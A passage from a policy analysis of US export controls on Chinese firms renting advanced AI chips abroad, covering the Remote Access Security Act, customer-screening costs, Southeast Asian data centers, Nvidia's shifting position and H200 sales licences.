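This argument is strong for American clouds but weak for foreign ones such as Aolani. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in other countries because American intelligence agencies have less power there. Section 744.24 may have accidentally given those companies a reason to move to American data centers, where the US government can see the most, because the rule appears not to cover chips in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close that route too. Congress could instead require American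 providers to report their large Chinese customers, which would preserve that visibility and provide the figures that ChinaTalk and King had to guess.

Supporters think the Act would help the US bargain even if BIS never used it, because Washington could threaten restrictions and offer to drop them in exchange for concessions. China can bargain too. It answered the 2025 Affiliates Rule by restricting rare earth exports, and both sides then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need.

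The dispute is also commercial. Supporters argue that rented chips help Chinese developers compete with the American companies that invested billions in the best models. Feith would measure success by worldwide sales of American models and cloud services, not by the number of chips sold in China. So far the competition is mostly on price, and Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

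### Uncertainty and the cost of checking customers

The main objection to the Remote Access Security Act itself is that the House version is too broad. Tan says industry groups and foreign governments are wary of such broad authority over a cross-border service, but does not name the groups. A Brazilian hospital chain choosing a cloud provider for the next ten years, for example, may pick a European one in case a US agency later requires a license for its account.

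BIS could address most of this concern with a rule as narrow as section 744.24, which poses no risk to the Brazilian hospital as a customer. But no rule written now can prevent a later administration from writing a broader one under the same statute. Limiting the Act to advanced chips would reassure foreign customers more than a promise from BIS would.

Checking customers would also cost money. BIS has too few people to do it, so providers would have to do most of the work, as Tan points out. Amazon and Microsoft already have departments that screen customers. A company with thirty employees and one data center would have to hire someone or pay a law firm, and it has fewer customers to spread the cost over. Tan suggests strict checks for companies on the Entity List and audits only when a customer rents more than a set amount of computing. That would exempt small rentals from audits, but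 a small provider whose main customer is a large Chinese company would still face them.

Several Southeast Asian companies depend heavily on Chinese customers. DayOne, a Singapore data center company, got 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters presumed to be ByteDance. The Korean journalist 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*, adds that DayOne raised about $3.67 billion in October to expand in Johor, so its lenders share the risk. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, also expects lenders to lose out because Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market.

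Early prices suggest a smaller shock. The price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, according to an index by Liquid Compute. The company's chief executive said Asian data centers were trying to find American renters for the capacity (Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). If Americans rent most of it, data centers will lose less than their dependence on China implies. But existing leases can run until February 17, 2027 without a license, which means much of the Chinese demand had not yet left the market.

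### The chip bills and Nvidia's changing position

Much of the industry's lobbying in 2026 was about the chip bills in the defense negotiations rather than the Remote Access Security Act. Objections to those bills have little in common with objections to the Act. A company can accept that BIS should control rentals and still think a tracking requirement will not work, or that a ban on selling Blackwells to China goes too far.

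The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). His account is believable because Nvidia already sells a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers, but a tool built for willing customers might not work against smugglers.

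In September, Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia had also opposed wider rules on overseas data centers, the news site The Information reported.

By early November, Nvidia had capped its cloud partners' Chinese business. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one response from the foreign providers: "It will definitely hurt business."

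On November 12, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid controversy over his relationship with a businesswoman suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Nobody has proved the spying allegations, and Nvidia did not explain the resignation. He returned by the end of the month, after President Trump vouched for him. On November 30, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced larger export control and national security programs (Dille, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026). Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that the company also told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments.

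By early December, Nvidia had moved from opposing limits on overseas rentals to imposing some itself. It is less clear whether Nvidia now supports the bills, because Huang did not confirm Senator Jim Banks's suggestion at the hearing that he had come to support the AI OVERWATCH Act. The new programs may reflect a real change of view, or they may be an attempt to show Congress that legislation is unnecessary.

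### Restricting rentals while licensing sales

The government restricts renting H100s in Malaysia but allows licensed sales of the H200, which has the same processing speed and more memory, to companies in China. According to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026), members of both parties want tighter limits on chip sales, and documents show that the administration approved very large sales.

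The two policies are fairly consistent in form, because BIS reviews both H200 sales and large overseas leases case by case, but the amounts are harder to reconcile. If all ten approved Chinese buyers each took their full allowance of 100,000 H200s, they would receive about a million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent in total. King reported a lower cap of 75,000 per customer, which would still allow 750,000 H200s in total.

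Restricting rentals would still reduce Chinese companies' access to Blackwells, which BIS does not license for sale to China. Chinese companies have rented these chips in large numbers, and each does the work of about two and a half H200s. Sales also have limits that rentals lacked before November, including the caps and the conditions on who may use the chips. A license to buy H200s is also worth more to Beijing, and so more useful to American negotiators, if Chinese companies cannot rent something better.

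Cutting off rented computing would achieve less as chip sales grow, because a company with enough H200s can train the same model it would have trained on Blackwells, using more chips and electricity. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put limits on sales into law, which would reduce the inconsistency of restricting rentals while allowing sales. The Remote Access Security Act would not address sales.

Beijing kept sales low for most of 2026, and Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China by April. According to AI Central, a newsletter, American conditions required the chips to stay in China, but Beijing told companies to use Nvidia's chips only in their overseas operations. The November rule makes Beijing's instruction much harder to follow. Beijing now has more reason to admit the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Those chips would replace more than half of the computing that ChinaTalk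 estimates Chinese companies rent.
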